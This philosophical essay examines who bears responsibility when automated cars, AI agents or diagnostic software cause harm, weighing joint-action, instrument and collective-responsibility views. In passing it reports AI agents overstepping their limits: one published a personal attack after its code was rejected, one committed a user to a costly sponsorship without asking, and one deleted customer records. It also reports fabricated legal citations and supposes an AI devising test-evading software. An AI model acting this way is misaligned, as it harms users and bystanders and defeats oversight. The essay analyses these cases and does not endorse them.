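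The difference is clearer if one party drops out. If Ben sprains his ankle, Anna cannot do what she intended by finishing the walk alone. If the woman falls asleep, a car whose goal is to reach her address can still achieve it. Some cars might detect that she was asleep and pull over, which looks more like concern for a joint activity. But an engineer could program a car to do this simply because the car is unsafe without a supervisor, so we can't infer from this behaviour whether the car has an intention about the two of them.

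Köhler concludes only that supervised agency is not enough for joint action. He leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that met Bratman's conditions. He expects most machines won't meet them, since people usually want a machine to perform a service, which it can do without intending that it and its users act together.

This expectation is less secure for machines that work closely with people. Some roboticists design robots that model a human partner's intentions and plan their own part around them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper about legal liability, notes that AI agents adjust their output to feedback, divide a user's goal into steps and keep track of the task over many exchanges. The partners in Bratman's account do similar things. But Yao denies that agents form shared intentions or make commitments, and calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity.

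On a functionalist view, a car can intend to reach an address if it has a state with the right causal role. By the same reasoning, an AI agent with a suitable state could intend that it and its user finish a report together. It would be hard to show that the agent has this state rather than the simpler goal of producing a report the user will accept.

Nyholm might answer that he never set the standard so high. When a parent has her child rake the leaves, the child may intend only to get the raking done, and not that he and his mother clear the lawn. Nyholm's own model of collaboration can therefore fail Bratman's first condition. This suggests that by "collaborative" Nyholm means little more than pursuing someone else's goal under that person's supervision. But he also explains it as doing things together with somebody else, and Köhler observes that the works he cites are about joint action.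 In the looser sense, a sheepdog collaborates with a farmer, and someone who says that the farmer is using the dog can accept this.

### Giving orders

Anna and Ben are equals, whereas the woman gives the car orders. Köhler considers whether this makes Bratman's account the wrong one to apply, and notes that in other work Nyholm says he has a hierarchical kind of collaboration in mind. Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law, has shown how to extend Bratman's account to such cases. In Shapiro's extension, Anna and Ben act together under an authority if three things are true:

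- What they do is a shared intentional activity.
- One of them, say Anna, has authority over the other in that activity.
- Anna intends that Ben adopt her orders as subplans and change his other subplans to fit, Ben intends to do this, and both intentions are common knowledge between them.

Equals adjust their plans to each other, whereas under an authority the subordinate does the adjusting. The car seems to do this quite well, since it works out a new route if the woman tells it to avoid the motorway. But the extension adds to Bratman's conditions without removing any. The drive must still be a shared activity, so the car must intend that they drive home as well as obey orders. Köhler has already argued that a supervised agent need not intend this.

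Shapiro prefers a weaker account, on which people who act together need only accept a shared plan. This account could cover an army clerk who does his paperwork without caring who wins the war. Köhler replies that we can just as easily describe the driver and her car as having no shared plan. This reply is the least developed part of his case. A functionalist might say that the car accepts the driver's plan if it stores the plan, changes its route to fit and pursues nothing incompatible with it.

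If that is enough, some machines act together with their supervisors. But that would help Nyholm's argument little, because the general isn't to blame for everything the clerk does. The general's blame depends on what she ordered, what she knew and what she could have prevented.

### Using an agent as an instrument

People already use agents as instruments when they ride horses, plough with cattle or use dogs to find drugs. Köhler counts many such animals as supervised agents, since they pursue goals under the control of people who can stop them. When a guard dog bites a postman, we can work out who is to blame by asking whether the people who trained, sold and kept the dog took the care they should have, without needing a theory of joint action.

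The person who trains and sells a police dog must train it well enough for the job, and in a way that gives its handler reasonable control. A dog that catches suspects but won't let go on command is not ready for sale. If the dog is dangerous, its training must reduce the danger. The seller must tell buyers about the remaining risks, make sure they know how to work with the dog, and make reasonable checks that the dog meets these standards. If she fails to do these things and something goes wrong, she is responsible.

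Köhler applies the same norms to people who design AI. A car company must train its software well enough for the roads it will drive on, and it must leave the driver reasonable control. It must build in safety measures against foreseeable harm and check that they work. By the same reasoning, it must warn drivers if the sensors are unreliable in low sun and not let them believe that a car needs no supervision when it does.

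The handler has duties too. She must keep the dog from harming bystanders and may not set it on an innocent person. She has to know what it might do, make sure it has the training for the work she gives it, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. If she uses it despite a foreseeable risk, she is responsible when that risk is too high or the harm too great.

The person who uses an automated car has similar duties. She must do her best to protect bystanders, and she may not deliberately use the car to cause unnecessary harm. She shouldn't use a system designed for motorways on a street full of schoolchildren. She also shouldn't modify the car in ways that make it more dangerous, for example by disabling the camera that checks whether she is watching the road.

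Köhler thinks the norms for AI should be stricter than those for animals. Designers have much more control over how a system behaves than breeders have over a dog, and he says users, too, have more control and can assess the risks better. His claim about users is doubtful. A handler may work with one dog for years and learn to read its moods, but a driver can't inspect her car's software, and an update may change it overnight. The case for strictness towards designers is better, because a software fault may be in every car of the same model, while bad training makes only one dog dangerous.

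Matthias would object that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. Köhler answers that this could mean two things. Sometimes people cannot predict a machine's behaviour at all, as with a chess engine that plays better than any human. The engine's moves don't hurt anyone, but someone who sends an armed robot to fight, knowing that its conduct is this unpredictable, is reckless and clearly responsible if it goes wrong. More often, engineers have tested a machine until it is reliable but cannot rule out a harmful failure, as with a well-trained attack dog. People who knowingly take this risk are often responsible for the harm, depending on how large the risk was and how bad the outcome. If the risk was small and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident.

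Köhler also argues that this minimal kind of agency makes no difference to blame. If a person can achieve her aim with either a dog or a machine that behaves randomly, and each has a 5 per cent chance of harming a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine.

Sparrow's commander is more like a dog handler than an officer ordering an artillery barrage. Sparrow excused the commander because her orders influence an autonomous weapon without determining what it does. A handler's orders don't fully determine whether her dog bites a man with his hands up either, but she is still responsible if she releases it knowing that it tends to do this. However, she is responsible for taking a serious risk with his safety, which is usually a lesser wrong than ordering the attack. If people want a culprit as guilty as a pilot who deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers,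 they may not find one under the instrument account.

Köhler thinks his account also explains the bank robbery, because the adult uses the child as an instrument. He admits that the case is messier than one with a machine. The child has goals of his own, so the adult controls him less than a driver controls her car, and his interests matter morally in a way that the car's probably don't. But the account doesn't cover the variant in which the robbery is the child's idea, because an adult who merely lets it happen isn't using him. She is at fault for failing to stop a child in her charge, regardless of whether he is her instrument or her partner.

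### Weaker kinds of partnership

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that even the word "collaboration" is misleading, because it assumes two parties who are, or behave as if they were, of similar status. They suggest that respect for human dignity and transparency may require a sharp distinction between "real and faux peers". Their objection is stronger against marketing an AI system as a co-worker than against Nyholm, who compares the car to a small child and says it can never be in charge.

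Philosophers who keep the language of partnership often ask less of the partners. A taxonomy from 2023 sorts interactions between people and machines by whether they share a goal and whether people have worked out in advance everything the machine might do. It separates these interactions from social partnership, which depends on what kind of beings the partners are:

| Kind of interaction | Shared goal | Machine's range of behaviour | Partnership | Example |
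|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | People may anticipate it fully or partly | Trivial | A robot vacuum cleaner keeps its distance from a cat |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by a person | People anticipate and program all of it | Weak | A robot passes parts to a worker in a fixed sequence |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by a person | People do not anticipate all of it | Weak | A rover learns its own way around an unknown planet |
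| Social partnership | Usually | Not the deciding factor | Strong | Two people plan and carry out a job |

The philosophers who proposed this taxonomy imagine a solar-powered rover that takes a winding route through the shade of a mountain instead of driving straight across sunlit ground. The scientists on Earth try to steer it back into the sun, and it warns them not to. Months later they discover that unknown energy fields would have drained its power on the sunny route. The rover has helped them learn something that nobody programmed into it. But its contribution is "blind", because only the scientists understand what the discovery means.

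On this view, strong partnership requires consciousness, and each partner must be a being that others can treat as an end in itself. It makes sense to trust such a partner, whereas we can only judge whether a machine is reliable. On the same view, machines can take part in joint action in a weak sense, because they can direct their behaviour at a shared goal and take account of what a person does, but they are still tools that serve human purposes.

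The taxonomy therefore supports Nyholm less than its vocabulary suggests. It allows a person and a machine to be partners by dropping the condition that Köhler said the car fails to meet. A driver and her car can both have the goal that she gets home even though neither intends that they drive there together. And if a machine can be both a partner and a tool, calling it a partner does not rule out that the person is using it as an instrument.

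The categories do not correspond to responsibility either. Matthias's learning Mars vehicle, one of his main examples of a responsibility gap, belongs with the rover under "cooperation". In the taxonomy, a machine moves from collaboration to cooperation when people can no longer anticipate all of its behaviour, and that unpredictability makes it harder to blame anyone for the result.

Strasser (2022), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, considers a machine a social partner if it uses social abilities, such as anticipating what someone will do, to contribute to a two-way exchange of information. She thinks it is wrong to describe such exchanges as tool use. A social partner need not be morally responsible, since animals can be social partners too. But she assumes that some machines might have a minimal form of moral agency, and asks how people and those machines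 would then share responsibility.

Strasser answers by challenging the comparison between machines and children. She says we usually give adults more responsibility partly because they can foresee more, choose between more actions and intervene more often. Their role also matters, since parents are responsible for their children whatever happens on a particular occasion. With a machine, ability can be a reason to give the person less responsibility, because the machine may handle more data and react faster than the person, who may have no idea what it will do next. The person is then in the position of the child. Strasser concludes that in some situations it seems plausible to divide moral responsibility between the person and the machine.

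But shooting better than the adult doesn't make a child more responsible for the robbery. We excuse him mainly because he doesn't properly understand why it is wrong, and fast reactions don't give a machine that understanding. Strasser is right that a person's responsibility may shrink when she can't foresee or stop what a machine does. But that doesn't mean the machine takes on the responsibility she loses, which may fall to its designer or to nobody.

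### Where the two readings differ

In Nyholm's own cases, the same people are responsible whether we see them as acting together with the machine or as using it as an instrument, though for different reasons. Köhler points out that Nyholm's five questions are the ones we would ask after an accident with any instrument.

The two readings can give different answers when nobody is supervising the machine. The team argument covers the AI agent that deleted customer records overnight only if checking its work in the morning counts as supervision. The instrument reading applies directly, as it does to someone who goes to bed leaving a dog in an unfenced garden. If he should have built a fence, being asleep does not excuse him. Nyholm allows that a responsibility gap might open if people lost control of their machines, but on the instrument reading, losing control may itself be what they did wrong.

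The readings can also differ when a machine does something outside its task. Yao describes a February 2026 case in which a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it few instructions and let it find bugs, submit changes, respond to other developers and write a blog. The operator did not review the post before it appeared.

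On a strict team reading, we would have to decide whether the operator and the agent carried out the attack together. It was probably outside any plan they could be said to share, and if so, the rule that a leader is responsible for what the team does doesn't settle whether the operator is responsible. On the instrument reading, we would ask whether he should have foreseen trouble when he gave an agent a public blog and checked nothing it wrote. If he should have, that is a reason to blame him even though he never wanted the attack.

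The choice between these readings may matter more in law. Yao sorts interactions into pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, in which the agent changes course without checking with the user. Ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings govern pure tool use. For collaborative planning, in which a person sets the goal and an agent plans the steps, Yao looks to the law on independent contractors, where the test is who controlled how the work was done. For drift, Yao draws on strict product liability and "frolic and detour", the doctrine on employees who leave their assigned work for business of their own.

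In one of Yao's examples, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the man shared or a means the agent chose without asking him.

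The answer could change who has to pay, but it has less effect on blame. Even if the man never accepted the sponsorship as part of the plan, he may have been careless if he knew the agent could commit his money and he could easily have prevented it. Yao uses Bratman's theory to diagnose where such interactions go wrong, but doesn't claim that the man and the agent really acted together.

Describing a person and a machine as a team can even suggest an excuse that the person doesn't have. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. Yao counts this as collaborative planning in which the human follows the machine's advice. If a junior colleague had made up the cases, the lawyers could have passed some of the blame to her, because she would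 have had to answer for her own work. ChatGPT could not answer for anything, so the lawyers alone were responsible for checking the citations. Nyholm would agree, but someone who believed the software was a real partner might expect to share the blame with it.

The team reading accounts more easily for people who supervise a machine without using it for their own purposes. In the Tempe crash, Uber was using the car to test its software, and the safety driver's job was to watch the road. Nyholm's questions lead first to her. Köhler writes mainly about users and designers, and the driver was neither in any ordinary sense. He could reply that a person can have a duty to take care with someone else's instrument, as a person walking a neighbour's dog does. The driver would then be responsible because she had accepted the job, and Uber because it was using the car.

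## Whether the team itself can be responsible

Uber is a company, so anyone who blames it for the death in Tempe is holding a group responsible. Nyholm can accept this, because he uses the idea of a team to look for responsible people, and a company consists of people. Some philosophers also claim that a person and a machine can form a unit that is itself responsible, even though the machine alone is not. "The team is responsible" can express either claim. The difference matters when every human in the team has a good excuse, because Nyholm would then have nobody to blame, while these philosophers could still blame the team.

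Suppose a radiologist is reading a scan of a man's lungs with software that marks suspicious spots. She notices a faint shadow and would normally order a second scan. But the software marks nothing, and it has been right in hundreds of earlier cases, so she reports that the lungs are clear. A year later the man learns that the shadow was a cancerous tumour. She would have caught it if she had been working alone. The hospital had chosen the software and set it to raise few false alarms. The man wants an apology and wants to know who is to blame.

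### How a company can be responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose conditions for agency Köhler adopts, explain in their book *Group Agency* (2011) how a group can hold views that most of its members reject. Suppose the three directors of the firm that makes the radiologist's software are deciding whether to release an update. They agree to release it if and only if it is accurate enough and doctors will find it easy to use.

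| | Accurate enough? | Easy to use? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for releasing the update and a majority votes against releasing it. A firm that has to justify its decisions to regulators can't keep deciding against the reasons it accepts. It might therefore have the directors vote only on the reasons and base the decision on those votes. Under that rule the firm releases the update, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If patients are harmed, Directors B and C can say that they opposed the release. On List and Pettit's view, the firm itself can still be responsible.

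They set three conditions for holding a group agent responsible for a choice:

1. The choice is morally significant, so the group could do something right or wrong.
2. The group has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options morally.
3. The group has the control it needs to choose between them.

The software firm can meet all three. Its directors can discuss whether the update endangers patients, ask the engineers for test results and hold the update back. The firm's understanding comes from the people in it, but its procedures turn their judgements into a decision that belongs to the firm.

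The radiologist and her software also face a morally significant choice, since they can send the man home or call him back. She supplies all of the pair's moral understanding, but that alone doesn't disqualify the pair, because a company gets its understanding from people too. However, the pair can't do anything with her understanding that she couldn't do herself. If the man complains that the software gives doctors false reassurance, the hospital can consider his complaint and change the setting. The radiologist can see that he is right, but she can't change the setting, and the software can't consider the complaint. The pair seems to meet the conditions only where she would meet them alone, and in those cases we can simply hold her responsible.

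A hospital rule could give the pair something more like a view of its own. Suppose patients get a second scan only if the radiologist and the software both find something suspicious. The decision may differ from what the radiologist believes, just as the firm's decision differed from what most of its directors believed. But the hospital wrote the rule and can change it, so the hospital is the responsible group agent, and the software is part of how it makes decisions.

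*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) takes a more generous view, arguing that a human and a machine can be a genuine collective agent without shared consciousness if their goals align, their functions complement each other and their interaction is stable. The radiologist and her software could meet these criteria. They share the goal of finding tumours, she knows the patient's history while the software detects tiny irregularities, and they have worked on hundreds of scans together. But an agent is not necessarily responsible for what it does, as Nyholm's example of the small child shows, and the pair could meet all three criteria without understanding why missing a tumour matters.

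### Extended agency

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) argues that we usually draw the boundary of the agent in the wrong place. He starts from Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between participating countries. Since the ranking is morally important, he asks who or what is responsible for it. His answer depends on who performs an action. A student looking up a book in a library's online catalogue can't do it without the database, the software and the hardware. Hanson infers that she and these components perform the action together, as what he calls an extended agency. If responsibility for an act lies with whoever performed it, the whole combination is responsible, which he calls joint responsibility.

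Hanson's earlier version of the argument, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere (2008) replied in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that an object doesn't become morally responsible just because it is a causally necessary part of the whole that acts. This objection applies less to Hanson's 2009 version, where he says it would be unwise, for now, to call computers responsible in their own right, and assigns responsibility to the whole rather than to any particular part. But he still infers what is responsible for an act from what the act required, the kind of step Giere rejected.

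It is also hard to say where an extended agency ends. The misreading required a scanner, a power supply and a patient who lay still. By Hanson's test, all three belong to the agent that missed the tumour, so the patient would be part of the agent responsible for missing his own cancer.

Hanson's best examples concern how tools change people. A man with a gun, he says, is a different subject from the same man without one. Similarly, the radiologist with the software dismissed a shadow she would otherwise have followed up. We need to study her and the software together to understand why she made the mistake, but that doesn't make the combination blameworthy. When a man shoots someone, the gun helps to explain the killing, but we still put the man on trial.

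An obvious objection is that we don't punish or reward machines. Hanson answers that we decide whether people are responsible before we decide what they deserve, as a criminal trial settles guilt before the sentence. But to settle guilt, courts consider whether the defendant understood what he was doing, so the order of a trial doesn't make such capacities irrelevant. Hanson adds that some penalties are directed at a combination of person and machine. He thinks a court that suspends a drunk driver's licence is breaking up an offending relationship between driver and car. The hospital could break up the radiologist's partnership with her software in the same way, and that might be sensible. But suspending the licence penalises only the driver, since other people can still drive the car.

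Joint responsibility does little to help the man with cancer. The team can't apologise to him, so the radiologist would have to do it on the team's behalf. If responsibility belongs to the team and not specifically to her, it is unclear whether she would be admitting her own fault or reporting the team's.

### Triadic agency

In the theory of triadic agency, people and artefacts also produce events together, but only the people are responsible for them. Artefacts have causal agency, the power to bring something about, but lack intentional agency. When people act with technology, the triad consists of users, who have a goal and ask designers to achieve it; designers, who create an artefact for that purpose; and the artefact, which contributes causal power.

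The main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 US regulators discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test. It reduced emissions during the test and turned off the emissions control equipment on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen's top managers were the users, since they wanted a car that met both its performance targets and the emissions standards. The engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. All three were necessary for the fraud, but only the managers and engineers could be guilty of it. The managers said the engineers had made the decision. Even if that is true, the managers had set the goals, and they may be to blame for a culture in which engineers were afraid to say they couldn't meet them.

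The theory's supporters also imagine a future Volkswagen that replaces its engineers with an AI, which invents the same trick when managers ask it to get the car through the test cheaply. They think that holding the AI responsible would make no sense and do no good. An AI without intentions can be neither malicious nor negligent, so attention would turn to the people who had conceived, designed, deployed or authorised it. But those people may not have foreseen the trick, and being the only possible culprits doesn't make them guilty.

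The missed cancer fits the triad less well, because the hospital, rather than the radiologist, asked the designers for the software. She used it because it came with her job. If we count both the hospital and the radiologist as users, we can use the theory to ask sensibly what each party should answer for. The hospital could apologise for choosing a setting that hid faint shadows, the designers are to blame if they exaggerated the software's accuracy, and the radiologist has to answer for setting aside her own doubt. But the theory does not make the team a further responsible party. Although it describes agency as shared between people and machines, it supports only the claim that thinking about the team helps us find responsible humans.

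### Human–machine collectives

Conradie, Kempt and colleagues (2025), in *Collectives in cases of human-machine interaction*, do argue for a further party, the collective of person and machine. They place relationships between people and machines on a spectrum, according to how deeply the two interact. They argue that as the interaction deepens, individual responsibility can no longer account for everything that responsibility is supposed to do, and we should turn to the collective. The relationship must reach a "meaningful level of interactivity", which requires the technology to be interactive and autonomous in the right way. The machine needn't be an agent, so the collective doesn't depend on the shared intentions that Köhler said a car lacks. We can then treat the person and the machine as a morally relevant collective without treating the machine as responsible or having to pick out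 particular humans.

A program that gives the radiologist a score after she has finished her report hardly interacts with her. A different program might highlight parts of the scan, answer her questions and revise its estimate when she tells it that the patient used to smoke. After ten minutes of this, it might be impossible to say which parts of the report are her own judgement, so if any pair should count as a collective, it is one like this.

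However, deeper interaction doesn't always reduce what we can expect of a person. If the radiologist can ask the software about the shadow, she has a chance to discover that it ignored everything below a certain size, which she couldn't have done with the simpler program. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues study a person and an AI tool as a coupled system. They argue that such tools can either enhance the user's moral agency or undermine her autonomy and so reduce her responsibility. We can't tell which has happened to the radiologist from the amount of interaction alone. It matters more whether she could question the software and whether the hospital let her overrule it.

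Conradie and colleagues defend their proposal on the pragmatic grounds that we have good reason to adapt our concept of collective responsibility if doing so would help us respond to possible responsibility gaps. People have changed such concepts before. The law treats a company as a person largely because it is useful to be able to sue it and make contracts with it. But usefulness is a better argument for liability, which can exist without fault, than for blame. Blaming someone means claiming that she did something wrong, which can be false even when blaming her is useful.

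### Networks that fit no model

A hospital may use hundreds of connected programs, which makes it harder to say which people and machines form a pair. In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues argue that some networks of people and AI fit neither of the usual models of responsibility. The individual model looks for a person who meets the control and knowledge conditions. Most versions of the collective model require members to know they belong to the group, identify with it, intend the outcome as that group, and contribute to that outcome. In a complex network, the outcome may come from feedback between the parts without anyone having intended or expected it.

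Suppose software in fifty hospitals learns from radiologists' reports. The radiologists trust the software, so they stop mentioning faint shadows that it hasn't marked. The software then learns to treat faint shadows as harmless and marks even fewer of them. No radiologist caused this decline by herself. The staff of the fifty hospitals don't see themselves and the software as one group, and they don't intend to miss tumours together.

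This shows that the radiologists and the software are not a group acting on a joint intention. A collective may still be responsible, because List and Pettit's conditions don't require every employee of a company to intend what the company does. The firm that retrains the software can check whether the software's reports are getting worse. If it never checks, we can blame the firm in the ordinary way.

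Lyreskog and colleagues propose a relational account, in which a person is always responsible *to* someone. Forward-looking responsibility means owing it to another person to see that something happens. The firm might owe it to patients to ensure that its software doesn't learn to repeat doctors' mistakes. Lyreskog and colleagues give this kind of responsibility priority over praise and blame, because it does more to maintain relationships and because the usual purpose of analysing a network is to improve it. This is a good way to run a hospital, but it is less useful to the man, who has already been harmed and wants to know whether anyone wronged him.

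Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reach a similar view from sociology and child psychiatry. They describe Noah, a fictional patient based on their observations, whose careful handwashing during the pandemic has become a compulsion. He tries a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability and gently alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy to resist the urge to wash. Noah, the wristband and his therapists influence one another, which Kropp and Renner call co-agency. They criticize the theory of triadic agency for largely overlooking how often people behave automatically, as Noah does when he washes his hands. A radiologist may also be acting largely automatically when she approves her ninetieth clear scan of the day.

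Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the relations between human and digital actors, so we cannot attribute it to any of them separately. Yet they also observe that people can deliberately change a technology while a technology cannot change itself, and that the decisive step is an organisation's decision to adopt AI. These observations seem to imply that separate actors can be responsible after all. If a clinic introduces a wristband that nobody has validated for children, we can blame the people who approved it, however complicated Noah's relationship with the wristband becomes.

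Their practical advice is easier to accept. They say therapists must remain able to assess a patient with and without the sensor data, and to disregard the data when the situation calls for it. For the radiologist, this might mean writing down her own opinion before the software displays its marks. The hospital would have to give her time for this. If it did and she skipped the step, she would have less excuse for dropping her doubt about the shadow.

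### Whether collective blame hides the gap

*Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) asks whether such extended entities could bear responsibility alongside or instead of the individuals we normally hold responsible. If the collective takes their place, every human may escape blame. The radiologist can say that the team read the scan, the hospital that it provided a good team, and the software firm that it supplied only one part. The man receives a letter in which "the team" expresses regret, and nobody changes anything. Kropp and Renner see this danger in their own account, warning that therapists, technicians and families may each feel no responsibility because they assume that others, or institutions, will take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Deborah Johnson raises a related objection, that treating computers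 as moral agents draws attention away from the people who create and use them.

Blaming the team also fails to close the responsibility gap when every human involved has a valid excuse. Suppose we blame the radiologist and her software as a pair. If the hospital reprimands her, she suffers for something that was not her fault. If it withdraws the software instead, no one bears the blame, because the software loses nothing.

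A defender of collective responsibility could point out that blaming a company is unfair in the same way. A fine hurts shareholders and employees who had no part in the wrongdoing, and most people accept this. But a company has its own money and reputation, and it can change its procedures in response to criticism. A radiologist and a program, as a pair, have none of these. A hospital could provide some of them, for instance by setting up a compensation fund for errors that doctors make with software. The fund would help patients, but the hospital, rather than the pair, would pay into it and run it.

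The better reply is that collective responsibility should add to individual responsibility without replacing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a similar idea to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who contrasts liability with accountability. Once a court has found someone liable, others may be excused. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, so holding one person accountable does not excuse the others. On this view, the man can ask how the radiologist and her software worked together, and still ask what she, the hospital and the firm each did.

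Looking at the pair as a unit can uncover faults that we would otherwise overlook. Suppose that out of 1,000 scans showing a tumour, the software alone would miss 100 and the radiologist alone would miss 100. If their errors are independent, and she orders another scan whenever either of them finds something, together they will miss about 10. If she has learned to accept whatever the software reports, they will miss 100, and her review adds nothing. Nobody can tell these situations apart by testing the software and the radiologist separately. The hospital has to test them together, and if it could easily have done so but never did, it is at fault.

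This is more useful to the man with cancer than blaming the pair. The hospital should apologise if it never checked how its doctors used the software. The radiologist should apologise for dismissing the shadow, though she is less to blame if she was trained to trust a clear result. But suppose the hospital had tested her and the software together, she had considered the shadow carefully, and the tumour was one of the ten that even a good pair would miss. Then neither she nor the hospital would have wronged him, and blaming the pair would not change that. They could still tell him how sorry they were, and the hospital could pay for his treatment.

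## Dividing responsibility among the humans involved

On Nyholm's account, several people can be responsible for one machine. In a reply published in 2019, de Jong argues that if we can't divide responsibility among them satisfactorily, a gap may remain. She accepts that automated cars do not act independently of people, but objects that one car can belong to two teams at once. Its owner sends it to the grocery store, while its manufacturer determines the route. Both work with the car but not with each other. They may want different things, and neither takes orders from the other.

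### One car in several teams

Suppose a woman sends her driverless car to collect her son from the station one wet evening, and it hits and kills a cyclist. Three other parties were involved. The maker designed the car and decided how it drives in bad weather. A supplier wrote the software that recognises cyclists. A remote monitor, who works for another firm, watches forty cars and can order any of them to stop.

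Investigators find that all four made mistakes. The owner had ignored a message about a dirty camera for a week. The supplier knew that its software often missed cyclists in heavy rain, but mentioned this only in the appendix to a technical manual. The maker's engineers never read the appendix and let the car drive in any weather. The monitor got a warning ten seconds before the crash, but he was busy with another car.

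Nyholm's five questions lead to all four parties. The monitor was supervising the car and could have stopped it, the owner started the trip, the maker chose the driving style, and the supplier knew most about how the software worked. De Jong imagines a similar case in which one person can stop the car, another can update it, a third can observe it, and the car follows the preferences of a fourth.

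In the bank robbery, one adult started, supervised and managed the crime, and so was clearly in charge. With the car, the owner started the trip, the monitor supervised it and the maker managed how the car drove, so nobody had all three roles. If three adults had divided the robbery this way, we would blame all three, because each would have known that she was helping to rob a bank. But the car's owner only knew that she was sending it to the station, so we have to look at what each party did wrong in its own part of the work.

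De Jong doubts that people in such cases collaborate in a way that makes them jointly responsible. She is probably right, but people can be to blame for the same harm without collaborating. If two strangers are both speeding when their cars collide and injure a pedestrian, both are to blame. The lack of collaboration matters mainly because it gives each party someone else to rely on. The maker can claim it counted on the monitor to stop the car, and the monitor can reply that he counted on the maker to keep its cars off the road in weather they couldn't handle. These excuses are good only if it was reasonable to rely on the other party, which is hard for the maker to argue because it had not read its supplier's manual.

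### Command responsibility

One way to avoid such arguments is to decide in advance who will answer for what the machine does, as an officer answers for her troops. De Jong describes three problems with this idea, all drawn from Danaher.

The blame a person receives may not match what they deserve. Suppose a country's law holds the senior managers of a machine's manufacturer responsible for every crash. Some crashes are nearly impossible to anticipate, and many people would think it unfair to blame a manager fully for a death she could not have foreseen. If courts apply the law anyway, they punish her more than she seems to deserve, but if they relax it, the blame may be much smaller than the harm.

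A strict standard might also discourage companies from building useful machines, the worry that led Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to spare manufacturers. Finally, it is hard to identify a commander without a chain of command like an army's. A car's parts and software often come from a network of firms with no clear hierarchy, and the head of the car company cannot give orders to the supplier's programmers or to the monitor.

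De Jong suggests Nyholm seems to favour a new regime of this kind. That is doubtful, since Nyholm thinks drivers and officers are already responsible because of how they supervise their machines. Military law is also less strict than the proposal. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a commander is guilty of her troops' crimes only if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. A similar rule for car companies would not punish a manager for a crash that no one could have foreseen.

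The lack of a hierarchy is harder to solve. To decide what a commander should have known, we need to know what information should have reached her. The supplier's warning about heavy rain never reached the maker's managers. We might blame the managers for having no system for reading such warnings, or the supplier for hiding the warning in an appendix, but naming a commander would not by itself settle whom to blame.

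### Not knowing who is responsible

If the police never discover who committed a murder, there is still a murderer. Likewise, if someone had erased the monitor's records before the investigators arrived, nobody could have found out whether he received a warning, but whether he was to blame would still depend on what happened that evening. A responsibility gap, in Matthias and Sparrow's sense, is different because it would remain even if we knew all the facts.

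De Jong's argument mostly shows that it is hard to find out who is responsible and how much. She says that the allocation "often remains unclear" and that in real situations it is probably not feasible to trace harm to particular people. She also describes cases in which we have identified the key people but can't rank them by blame. Perhaps there is no exact answer to whether the supplier is more to blame than the maker. Even so, both can clearly be to blame, just as two men can both be tall when we can't say which is taller.

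Not knowing who is responsible still has serious consequences, because it is unfair to punish anyone without evidence, and the companies involved often hold that evidence. After a Tesla killed a young woman in Florida in 2019, her family sued the company. According to Michigan Public (2025), the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who found crucial crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. A company that loses or withholds such records makes it harder to tell who caused a crash, and it can be to blame for that even if the crash was not its fault.

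### The problem of many hands

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, credit Dennis Thompson with naming the problem of many hands in 1980. Dividing responsibility among many people is difficult partly because an outsider can't easily find out who in a large organisation knew what. But the problem can arise even when we know exactly what everyone did.

Suppose ten firms each supply a component for a car. Each component has a fault that causes about one fatal crash in a million trips, which experts consider acceptable for a single component. Together they cause about ten, which the same experts would consider far too many. When the car kills someone, each firm can truthfully say that its component met the standard.

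Somebody can still be to blame, because somebody should have added up the risks. The obvious candidate is the carmaker, which chose the components and put them together. If it never added up the risks, it was careless, even though every supplier was careful. There would be a gap in responsibility only if nobody had the job of considering the car as a whole and nobody should have assigned that job. Involving many people makes such a gap more likely, but not inevitable.

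Braham and van Hees similarly complain that philosophers throughout the debate have been too quick to conclude that individuals bear too little responsibility for what they do together. They blame the methods philosophers use to analyse such cases.

### Whether shares of blame add up

Nyholm could answer de Jong by blaming each of the four parties for its own mistake. De Jong replies that these shares of blame would still have to add up to the appropriate total. Ignoring a dirty camera or looking at the wrong screen for ten seconds may be a fairly small mistake, and the cyclist's family might feel that four mild reprimands are too little blame for a death.

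But the same mismatch can occur when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at her radio and kills a pedestrian has made a small mistake with a terrible result. People disagree about how much the result should add to her blame, but nobody thinks she is blameless. The family wants more punishment than anyone deserves, which may point to a partial retribution gap but does not show that no one is responsible.

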